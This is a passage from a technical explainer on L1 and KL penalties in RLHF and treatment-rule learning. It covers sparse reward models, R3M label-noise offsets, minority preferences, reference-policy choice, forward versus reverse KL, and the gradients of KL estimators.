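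The changed parameters were spread across nearly all layers. In two experiments, the researchers went back to the starting model and trained only the parameters that had changed. The result matched or beat full training on every test they ran. They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers close to what the model already produces. KL penalties and limits on the size of each update had little effect on sparsity.

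Part of the sparsity may come from how the models store numbers. The comparison used a 16-bit format called bfloat16 and treated differences of up to 0.00001 as zero. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase an update smaller than half of that and leave the parameter looking unchanged.

These findings do not show that an L1 penalty would help. An L1 penalty on the parameters would pull everything the model has learned towards zero, whereas a sparse update changes only a few parameters and leaves a dense model dense. The penalty that matches the finding is $\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_1$, where $\theta_0$ holds the parameters before training. It corresponds to a prior belief that most parameters should stay where they are. But training already leaves most of them there, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether forcing more of them to stay would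 reduce overfitting. Their experiments with partial training do not show how to avoid a full training run, because they needed one to learn which parameters to train.

### When an L1 penalty fails

An L1 penalty does badly when many inputs each have a small real effect. Suppose a drug's average benefit is zero, and 100 independent characteristics, all with standard deviation 1, each change the benefit by 0.1 per unit. The benefit then varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimate of each effect has a standard error of 0.1, screening out noise among 100 estimates takes a $\lambda$ of about 0.3. At that strength, only about two of the 100 real effects keep nonzero weights, and the rule picks the better option for about 55% of patients. Without a penalty, it picks the better option for about 75%. An L2 penalty gives the same 75%, because it shrinks all the weights by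 the same factor and leaves the choices unchanged.

This failure shows up when the designer tunes $\lambda$. Performance on fresh data keeps improving until $\lambda$ is at or near the bottom of the range. An L2 penalty does better than L1 when each is set to its best strength. The number of selected inputs also keeps growing as more records come in, instead of leveling off.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem: the list of selected inputs can change from sample to sample while the quality of the decisions stays about the same. If two inputs are identical, the L1 penalty is the same for a weight of 1 on one of them as for 0.5 on each. If they are nearly identical, small differences in the sample determine which one stays. An L2 penalty would share the weight, since the squares of two weights of 0.5 add up to only 0.5, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1. In the diabetes study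 by Liu, Wang and Zeng, on average only about a third of the characteristics selected in either of two random halves of the data were selected in both. Correlation may have contributed, but with about 170 patients in each half, noise alone could also explain it.

An unstable list may do no harm to patients as long as the inputs stay correlated. But it misleads anyone who reads it as a medical finding, and the rule can fail at another hospital where the two inputs aren't correlated. Liang, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation and inference on high-dimensional individualized treatment rule in observational data*, offer a proper test of whether a characteristic drives a rule. They predict the characteristic from all the others, keep only the part the others don't explain, and check whether giving that part some weight would improve the rule's fit. Errors in the other weights have little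 effect on this check, and with enough data it yields valid confidence intervals. They fit the models of outcomes and treatment assignment on separate patients, so those models' errors don't distort the result.

Whether a rule is sparse also depends on how the designer describes the inputs. In the example with 100 small effects, the designer could replace the characteristics with 100 new inputs, one of which is their sum divided by 10. The whole benefit would then depend on that single input, with an effect of 1.0 and the same standard error of 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the penalty would keep it, with a weight of about 0.7, and the rule would be nearly perfect, even though the patients and the drug are the same. For the same reason, measuring a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms changes how heavily an L1 penalty falls on it, which is why Liu, Wang and Zeng put all the inputs on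 a common scale first.

A poor choice of inputs can look like too strong a penalty. In the simulation where outcomes depended on squares, A-learning could use only the original characteristics. Even with 400 patients, it selected one important characteristic in just 36% of runs at the first stage and 11% at the second. Liu, Wang and Zeng attribute this to the misspecified model, although that characteristic was also correlated with others. Fang and Liu avoided the problem in their own nonlinear simulation by adding the square of every characteristic to the candidate inputs. With 50 characteristics and 500 patients, the penalty then cut the error from 24.8% to 12.5% in one case, but the candidates in that simulation were certain to include the right squares.

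A designer can test for this failure by rewriting some of the inputs, such as replacing two blood pressure readings with their average and difference, and training again. If the new rule does much better or worse on fresh data, the result depends on how the inputs are described as well as on the evidence.

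## Using L1 penalties on noisy human comparisons

In RLHF, developers can apply an L1 penalty when they fit the reward model to people's choices, before they train any policy. The penalty belongs on the reward model's weights if developers believe people judge answers by a few features, or on a separate correction for each comparison if they believe only a few recorded choices are wrong.

### Few features drive preferences

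A reward model usually consists of a language model without its last layer, which turns a question and an answer into a list of $d$ numbers, and a new last layer that combines these features into a score. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, analyse the case in which the features are fixed, the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and at most $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero. People choose between answers as in the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. With $x^w_i$ for the features of the chosen answer and $x^l_i$ for those of the rejected one, the L1 method minimises

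$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot(x^w_i-x^l_i)}}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1.$$

The error in their theorems is the squared difference between the estimated and true reward gaps, averaged over the $n$ comparisons in the data. If all $d$ features may matter, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is of order $d/n$. If only $k$ matter, it falls to order $(k/n)\log(d/k)$. The logarithm appears because the data must also identify which features matter. The number of ways to choose $k$ features from $d$ has a logarithm of about order $k\log(d/k)$, and each comparison supplies at most one bit.

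The method that reaches this rate tries every set of $k$ features, which takes far too long. The L1 penalty comes close, with an error of order $(k/n)\log d$, but only under a "restricted eigenvalue" condition. This condition roughly requires that any error in the weights that falls mostly on $k$ features noticeably changes the predicted reward gaps in the data. It can fail when features are nearly identical. Without it, the guarantee weakens to $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$.

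With $d = 2{,}048$ features, of which $k = 100$ matter, and $n = 10{,}000$ comparisons, the rate without sparsity is 0.20 and the best sparse rate is 0.030. The L1 rate is 0.076 with the condition and 0.28 without it. These figures omit the constants, which are large. For a Bradley-Terry model whose true reward gaps never exceed 1, the full L1 bound exceeds 500, although the squared error can't exceed 4. The theorem is useful for showing how the error grows with the number of features. Doubling that number doubles the rate without sparsity, but adds only 0.007 to the best sparse rate and to the L1 rate with the condition, and 0.012 to the L1 rate without it.

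Under the theorems, $\lambda$ should be proportional to $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$. This decreases more slowly than the $1/n$ penalty that a fixed Laplace prior on the weights would give in this objective, because the penalty has to stay above the noise in thousands of irrelevant features. In simulations with 100 features, the best $\lambda$ also fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Yao and colleagues then used the rule

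$$\lambda = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta with 2,048 features, training only the last layer. One dataset contained people's choices between machine-written answers, and the other contained human-written answers. The penalty improved accuracy on test comparisons by at least 3%, with no tuning of $\lambda$. They didn't compare it with a tuned L2 penalty, so some of the gain may come from shrinking the weights at all. With 800 comparisons, the smallest number reported, the model had more weights than data.

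On the first dataset, the penalty kept about 92 features with 800 comparisons ($\lambda = 0.018$) and about 154 with 3,200 ($\lambda = 0.009$). As noted earlier, a count that keeps growing with the data is one sign that many inputs each have a small effect. With only two sample sizes, we can't tell whether this count would level off.

When the researchers trained the whole network, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points across three models and two datasets. Llama-3.2-1B went from 66.8% to 67.7% on the first dataset. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers tried 13 penalty strengths and reported the one with the best average accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the features change during training. A network can halve the penalty without changing any reward by doubling its features and halving its last-layer weights.

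*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence that few features drive preferences. It found that a small number of interpretable features accounts for most of what is predictable about people's choices in seven datasets. But those features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each input with a few active features. Preferences can depend on only a few of these features and still depend on many of the 2,048 raw numbers, just as the drug benefit in the previous section depended on one input or a hundred, depending on how the inputs were described.

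### Few labels are wrong

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, leave the reward model's weights alone and give each comparison its own offset $\delta_i$. The probability of the recorded choice becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m_i+\delta_i)}}, \qquad m_i = r(\text{chosen}_i)-r(\text{rejected}_i),$$

and each offset adds $\lambda|\delta_i|$ to the loss for its comparison. A positive offset explains a surprising choice without any change in the rewards, and the penalty makes such explanations costly. They call the method R3M. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters (Long Version)* (2013) used the same device for ordinary classification. Its advantage over a single error rate for the whole dataset is that it can target individual examples.

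Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm first computes the gap $m_i$ under the current reward model and sets

$$\delta_i = \max\!\Big(\log\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\big)-m_i,\ 0\Big).$$

It then holds the offset fixed and takes one gradient step on the reward model. The formula is exact, so the extra computation is negligible.

In that step, a comparison's weight is one minus the probability the model gives the recorded choice. The offset raises this probability to $1-\lambda$ whenever it would otherwise be lower, so no comparison has a weight above $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the weights are as follows.

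| Reward gap in favour of the recorded choice | Offset | Weight without offsets | Weight with offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 2.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| −5 | 5.85 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

A label that contradicts the model by a gap of 2 loses about two thirds of its influence, but it still has more weight than a label the model already fits well. R3M therefore limits the effect of suspect labels without removing them. At $\lambda = 0.3$, even a comparison between two answers with equal scores gets a nonzero offset, so a nonzero offset doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

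Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots. They generated comparisons from the true reward, then corrupted them. "Irrational" corruption flips the labels with the largest true reward gaps, the worst possible mistakes. The table gives the learned policy's return as a fraction of the return from training on the true reward, first for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and then for R3M.

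| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

With a quarter of the labels flipped, both methods failed on all three robots, though R3M did slightly better. "Myopic" corruption gives too much weight to the last moments of each clip. At the strongest setting, a factor of 0.3 per step, R3M raised the HalfCheetah score from 0.69 to 0.79. "Stochastic" corruption makes choices more random when the two clips are close in reward. At the middle level, R3M raised the Hopper score from 0.41 to 0.65.

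R3M did better in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot, corruption type and rate, but it had an advantage in tuning. The settings of both methods were chosen by the return of the resulting policy, and R3M was tuned over nine values of $\lambda$ as well as the shared settings. Many of the differences are also smaller than the standard deviation over ten runs. The stochastic results don't support the belief that few labels are wrong, because stochastic corruption is Bradley-Terry noise with all the rewards divided by a constant. The ordinary fit already uses the right model for this noise, so R3M must help there for some other reason.

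For language models, Bukharin and colleagues added the offsets to DPO, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. They trained Llama-2 7B on two public datasets without adding any labelling errors. An AI judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared each trained model's answers to 800 prompts with the reference model's. The win rate rose from 59.9% with ordinary DPO to 64.1% with R3M in dialogue, and from 57.7% to 62.1% in summarising online posts. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Dropping suspect comparisons and training again did slightly better than R3M in summarisation, at 62.6%, but much worse in dialogue, at 55.1%, and took twice the computation. R3M also beat DPO when the researchers flipped a random share of the labels.

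R3M gave nonzero offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarisation ones. The judge agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, so some are probably mistakes, but the percentages aren't estimates of the error rate. For summarisation, R3M tried penalty strengths of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. At 0.75, a comparison gets an offset when the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 25%. If people chose the better answer 80% of the time on every pair, a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model would give each of the other choices a probability of 20%, so they would all get offsets.

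The theoretical guarantee for R3M depends on how errors accumulate. With $s$ corrupted comparisons out of $n$, the squared error in the rewards is at most a constant times

$$\frac{s}{n}+\frac{\text{number of question–answer combinations}}{n}.$$

The first term vanishes only if the number of errors grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If $s$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$, 10,000 comparisons contain 100 errors and a million contain 1,000, so the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But developers who hire more annotators of the same quality should expect a constant error rate. At 5%, the first term stays at 0.05 however much data they collect. The robot experiments also used constant rates, so the guarantee does not cover them.

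The theorem doesn't explain R3M's advantage over an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit either. It sets $\lambda = 1/n$ in an objective that averages over comparisons, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ for each comparison in the algorithm. At that strength, the update sets every offset to zero and R3M becomes the ordinary fit. The guarantee therefore also holds without the offsets, and only the experiments support using strengths below 1.

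### Sparse priors on reward factors

A third method returns to the belief that few features matter, but lets the model learn the features. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as

$$r = \sum_j \theta_j\Phi_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the strength of factor $j$ in one answer and $\Phi_j$ is the weight of that factor for all answers. None of these numbers can be negative. The aim is for each answer to activate few factors, and for the shared weights to switch off factors that reward something irrelevant, such as length.

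Every $\theta_j$ and $\Phi_j$ has the prior density $e^{-x}$ for $x \ge 0$, which is the positive half of a Laplace distribution, so finding the most probable values would mean using an L1 penalty of strength 1. The method instead learns a probability distribution for each factor and penalises its KL divergence from the prior. This KL penalty applies to the reward factors and doesn't involve a reference policy. Exact zeros come from a function in the network that replaces negative numbers with zero. As with the Laplace prior earlier, averaging over a posterior doesn't produce them.

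The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model scores the right answer higher. Each is a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 comparisons. For the last two columns, a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

| Test | Ordinary | Non-negative | Ordinary, 25% noise | Non-negative, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | 68.8 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 71.8 |
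| HHH Alignment | 70.3 | 83.6 | 61.5 | 78.3 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 72.5 | 61.1 | 67.6 |

The non-negative model is better in every row, and noise lowered its score less than the ordinary model's on every test except RewardBench. Its lead over the strongest competing method, InfoRM, was much smaller. Without added noise, InfoRM scored 71.2% on RewardBench and 83.9% on HHH Alignment. The gain is also smaller when the starting model is already good. An 8-billion-parameter reward model rose only from 93.1% to 93.6% on RewardBench.

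It's unclear how much of this comes from the prior. The main experiments multiply the KL penalty by only $10^{-5}$, and making it ten times weaker left the RewardBench score almost unchanged, at 72.7%. The non-negative factors and the random sampling during training may matter more than the prior.

The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12 on pairs where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. But accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the model still gives the worse answer a higher reward in nearly two thirds of them.

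Duan and colleagues also trained two language models with the new reward model and tested them on eight benchmarks. The article reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting models, but the individual scores average to gains of 7.5 and 0.2. More than half of the first model's gain comes from a single trivia benchmark, and four of the five competing methods had a higher average on the second model. In a blind test on 50 pairs of answers, two experts preferred the first trained model 51% of the time and its starting model 31% of the time. The test didn't include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, so it can't show what the sparse prior contributed.

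### Minority tastes that look like errors

R3M can't distinguish a mistaken choice from one made by someone with different tastes. Suppose many people compare the same two answers, A and B, and some consistently choose B because they like short answers. The table gives the probability of choosing A under the fitted reward model.

| People who choose A | No offsets | R3M, λ = 0.75 | R3M, λ = 0.3 |
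|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 87% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

At $\lambda = 0.3$, a 40% minority counts as if it were 20%, and more data of the same kind won't change that. At $\lambda = 0.75$, only small minorities lose influence. They lose it before policy training, which can reduce a minority's influence further even with a KL penalty.

Real disagreement between annotators is common enough to matter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In a hand-checked sample of these disagreements, the most common cause was differing views on how long an answer should be, which played a part in 38% and 44% of cases. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14%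 and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes, and over 75% involved taste or an unclear request.

Researchers treat such pairs in opposite ways. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, groups noisy labels with real minority views as "minority preferences" and corrects both towards the general public's preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a model for a minority group and keeps only the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the group's label, which are the pairs that R3M would discount. Filtering out pairs with a low reward gap, an alternative listed in *PORT* (2026), has the same weakness as R3M. Simple label smoothing treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, so it neither singles out the minority nor identifies the mistakes.

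To check which case applies, a developer needs to know who gave each label. If R3M flags 10% of all comparisons, an annotator with 200 labels should have about 20 flags, give or take 4, so 40 flags would be too many to attribute to chance. The cause could be carelessness, or the tiredness and other changes in an annotator's condition that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes. It could also be the prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and an annotator who received many of those would collect more flags, so the developer should compare annotators on similar prompts.

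A stable taste should also predict new choices. The developer can fit separate weights for length, format and caution to half of an annotator's labels and test them on the other half. Movva and colleagues found that weights specific to each annotator improved predictions. Such an improvement would rule out random slips as the explanation but could still come from a misread instruction, so someone has to check what the weights reward. Holding out whole sessions helps to distinguish a lasting taste from the effects of one bad session.

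Asking the same people again is a more direct test. Suppose someone with a firm taste repeats a flagged choice 90% of the time, while someone who slipped repeats it 10% of the time. If people repeat half of the flagged choices, those choices may be an even mixture of tastes and slips. People who choose at random would also repeat half of their choices, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some labels have no preference behind them. Asking twice more separates the two explanations. People would repeat the original choice both times in 41% of cases if the choices were an even mixture, and in 25% if they were random.

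Some labeling errors can be detected without a second annotator. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards a comparison when the chosen answer has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, because the label contradicts itself. It keeps cases in which annotators agree on the better answer but differ in how they grade the two.

Developers often can't run these checks on downloaded data. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major public datasets contain either one annotator's label or a single consensus label for each pair. Developers who collect new comparisons can record who made each one and have several people judge at least a random sample of pairs. If the flagged choices reflect taste, developers can fit a separate reward model for each group, or predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single score. In experiments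 by Zhang and colleagues, predicting a range made it easier to tell which pairs people disagree on.

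## Setting up a KL penalty: reference, direction and estimate

Developers train a policy on a reward model or a rule that scores answers, usually with a KL penalty. Programs that seem to implement the same penalty formula can behave very differently, and some apply no penalty at all. Developers have to choose a reference policy, decide whether it or the trained policy comes first in the formula, and estimate the KL divergence from samples.

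### The reference policy

Most developers use a language model's starting version as the reference. This encodes a belief that the model's answers are mostly acceptable and that training should only change how often it gives each of them. That belief is reasonable for a model that already does the task fairly well, but poor for one that rarely succeeds. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, a policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from the reference.

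For logged decisions, the natural reference is the logging policy. Choosing it expresses a belief that the doctors or engineers who made the decisions had good reasons, including some that the data don't show. A penalty towards the logging policy also discounts actions with few records, as described earlier. A penalty towards the starting model in RLHF may not do this. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that developers usually collect comparisons from an earlier model or a mixture of models. An answer can then be common under the reference but rare in the data used to train the reward model.

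Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use a reference that moves. EMA stands for exponential moving average, and the reference's parameters follow the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

They got the best results with $\eta = 0.99$ and an update every ten training steps, which halves the starting model's share of the average about every 690 steps. Using this average as the reference amounts to believing that the policy's latest changes are its least reliable.

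To see what that does, consider a single parameter that the reward keeps pushing in one direction with gradient $g$. Let $\alpha$ be the learning rate and $c$ the curvature of the KL divergence, which sets how fast the penalty grows with distance. If the reference moves at every step, Zhang and Ba's equations imply that the gap between policy and reference settles at

$$\frac{\alpha g}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta c}.$$

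If $\alpha\beta c = 0.09$ and the reference is fixed ($\eta = 1$), the policy stops after moving as far as 11 unpenalised steps would take it. With $\eta = 0.99$, the gap between the policy and the reference settles at the distance of 10 unpenalised steps, but the reference follows the policy, and both keep moving at a tenth of the unpenalised speed. A moving reference therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it goes. The slower change gives random errors time to cancel out, but the policy can still drift towards answers that a reward model consistently overrates. The same drift can happen when a developer periodically resets the reference to the current policy.

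The moving reference helped in Zhang and Ba's experiments. On six mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 43.0% before training, 50.3% after GRPO with a fixed reference, and 52.8% with a moving one. On seven sets of questions that a 3-billion-parameter model answered with the help of a search engine, the average rose from 31.2% to 34.8%. Both tasks have checkable rewards, so the experiments didn't test how well a moving reference works with a flawed reward model.

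As the formula for the tilted policy showed, reverse KL rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference, such as a drug that the doctors in the log never prescribed. This is often right, since the log contains no evidence about the drug. A designer who has evidence from elsewhere, such as a trial at another hospital, must add the drug to the reference by hand. If the drug's reference probability is 0.1%, a policy that gives it to everyone has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference, which is a penalty of 0.69 in reward at $\beta = 0.1$.

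A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the ban isn't absolute. But the policy starts at the reference and learns only from answers it samples, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost never come up.

### Reverse or forward KL

Reverse KL averages over the learned policy's actions, and forward KL averages over the reference's. Suppose the reference solves a problem with algebra 49% of the time and with geometry 49% of the time, and writes nonsense the other 2%. The table compares two learned policies with this reference.

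| Learned policy | Probability of algebra, geometry, nonsense | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly algebra | 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Both methods, more nonsense | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Reverse KL penalizes the nonsense more, because the policy often does something that the reference rarely does, while forward KL penalizes the loss of geometry more. If the policy drops geometry entirely and uses algebra instead, the penalty is 0.68 nats under reverse KL and infinite under forward KL.

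Reverse KL is the better choice for a designer worried about poorly covered actions. Suppose the policy moves 20% of its probability, taken proportionally from all other actions, to an action that the reference never takes. The reverse penalty is then infinite, while the forward penalty is 0.22 nats.

The case for forward KL is that it preserves variety. Researchers often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and blame it when a language model ends up with a single way of solving each problem. At the optimum it doesn't have this effect, since the tilted policy $\pi^*$ keeps equally good answers in their original proportions. Forward KL does the same. Wherever the reference probability is positive, setting the derivative of the penalised reward equal across actions gives

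$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\nu - r(a)},$$

where $\nu$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The two directions differ in how they treat wrong answers. Suppose again that the reference is right 20% of the time and that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At $\beta = 0.5$ both directions give a policy that is right 65% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy under reverse KL is right more than 99.9% of the time, but under forward KL it is right only 92% of the time, because dropping the reference's mistakes is expensive.

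Training doesn't always reach the optimum, so the choice also needs experimental evidence, and two studies disagree. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and writing SQL database queries. After training with reverse KL or no penalty, the models could still solve only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Their pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right, also fell. Forward KL beat GRPO on pass@k and single-attempt accuracy.

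*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with reverse KL for a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on about 12,000 math problems. The table gives the model's pass@16 with the k3 estimate, defined in the next part of this section.

| Test | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8% | 75.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 32.2% | 22.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 18.9% |
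| AMC 2023 | 79.2% | 70.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6% | 53.1% |
| MinervaMath | 48.0% | 46.4% |

Reverse KL is ahead on five of the six tests, but the ranking is fragile. When Yao and colleagues subtracted an average from the penalty so that it wouldn't always push in one direction, reverse KL's score on MATH500 fell to 68.3%, below the 75.2% that forward KL scored with the same change.

They attribute this to forward KL keeping the policy more random than is useful for mathematics, which fits the calculation above. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by applying forward KL only to problems that the starting model already solved reliably. They used answers sampled from that model in advance and kept a problem only if its stored answer was correct. Harder problems had no penalty. In effect, the penalty reinforced the model's own correct answers without pushing it to preserve its mistakes.

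Yao and colleagues applied the penalty to every problem and estimated it from the learned policy's own answers. This estimate works badly for forward KL because once the policy has nearly stopped using geometry, its samples rarely include any. These differences could explain the disagreement, but so could model size or the SQL task. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

The search-engine experiments by Zhang and Ba suggest that randomness matters more than the direction of the KL penalty. Forward KL averaged 42.3% and reverse KL 36.4%. When they added a term that moves some probability from the most likely tokens to the rest, reverse KL rose to 42.5% and forward KL hardly changed. A developer who wants more variety can therefore add such a term and keep reverse KL's protection against actions the reference rarely takes.

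### Estimating the divergence from samples

No program can sum over every possible answer, so training estimates the divergence from answers that the policy samples. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The estimate is therefore a sum over tokens too. For a sampled token, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Three estimates are in common use, all from a 2020 blog post by the researcher John Schulman:

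$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5. For token A, $u$ is 0.56, so $k_1$ is 0.59, $k_2$ is 0.17 and $k_3$ is 0.14. For token B, $u$ is 5. The true divergence is 0.37 nats, and its derivative with respect to the probability of A is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2. The derivative is positive because making A more probable moves the policy further from the reference.

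| Estimate | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average | Derivative, estimate in the reward | Derivative, estimate in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 2.2 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | −1.1 | 2.2 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | −2.2 | 4.4 |

Both k1 and k3 are unbiased estimates of the divergence. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and varies less when the two policies are close. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and the last two columns show that an unbiased estimate can have the wrong gradient.

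The reason is that the average of an estimate depends on the policy in two ways. Changing the policy changes how often each token comes up, and it also changes the estimate for a given token. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\sum_a \pi(a)\,k(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,k(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) + \sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla k(a).$$

Subtracting the estimate from the reward gives only the first term, because training treats rewards as fixed numbers and adjusts how often the policy chooses each token. Adding the estimate to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates and minimises, gives only the second term, because the software can't differentiate through the random choice of a token.

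For k1 the second term is always zero, so putting k1 in the reward gives the whole gradient, and putting it in the loss gives no penalty on average. Putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL, and that gradient is 4.4 in the example. Putting k3 in the reward can move the policy away from the reference. In the example, the rare token B gets a penalty of 2.39 and the common token A only 0.14, so training makes B even rarer. With k1 in the reward, B gets a bonus of 1.61 instead.

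*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradients of k1 and k3 for whole answers, with each estimate placed in either the reward or the loss. Only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for reverse KL. The usual version of GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so a developer who leaves its penalty unchanged is applying something close to forward KL, token by token. Published comparisons of forward and reverse KL are therefore hard to interpret unless they include both the estimate and its placement.

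### What the wrong gradient does in training

Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with each combination, at strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The results mostly match the derivation. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some strengths for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. Where it was stable, the models did about as well as with no penalty. The term averages to zero but still adds noise to every step, which may explain the instability. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every strength.

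Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss trained stably, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen trained with k1 scored on average 6% higher in relative terms than with k3 on two mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama scored 16% and 4% higher. In a separate run with Qwen, the researchers put each estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, as the derivation would suggest.

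This comparison doesn't control for the strength of the penalty, which can differ at the same $\beta$. In the two-token example, k3 in the loss pulls the policy back twice as hard as k1 in the reward. Weaker penalties generally gave better scores in these experiments, so some of k1's advantage could come from its penalty being weaker in practice. Comparing the two at equal distances from the reference would settle this.

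Large training runs are often asynchronous, which means that slightly outdated copies of the policy write the answers. None of the four combinations of estimator (k1 or k3) and placement (reward or loss) then has the right gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles with copies up to 20 updates old and $\beta = 0.005$. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with either of the other two combinations or with no penalty.

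### DeepSeek's correction and other repairs

DeepSeek corrects the estimate inside the loss. Its report on a 2025 model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), multiplies k3 by the token's probability under the current policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that wrote the answer:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left(u - 1 - \log u\right).$$

This ratio reweights the tokens to match how often the current policy would choose them. The software also differentiates the ratio, which restores the missing half of the gradient. In the two-token example, if the current policy wrote the answer, the ratio is 1 and the derivative becomes 4.4 − 2.2 = 2.2, the correct value.

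The correction matters most for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, so that $u = 500$. With plain k3 in the loss, a single sample of this token pushes its log-probability up with a weight of 499. With the correction, the weight is $\log 500$, or 6.2. DeepSeek says these very large weights cause noisy updates that gradually degrade the model's answers. It sets the strength of the corrected penalty separately for different kinds of task.

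Zhang and Ba reduce the noise in another way, by computing the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens at each position in an answer and sampling one more token to represent the rest. Using all the tokens would be exact but take a lot of memory, because modern vocabularies have 130,000 to 260,000 of them. With 32 tokens, forward KL scored 42.3% on the search questions, compared with 34.8% for k3 in the loss. Both used a moving reference, and both have the gradient of forward KL on average, so the gain probably comes from the lower noise. Leaving out the extra sampled token made almost no difference, at 42.2%.

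### Penalties on whole answers

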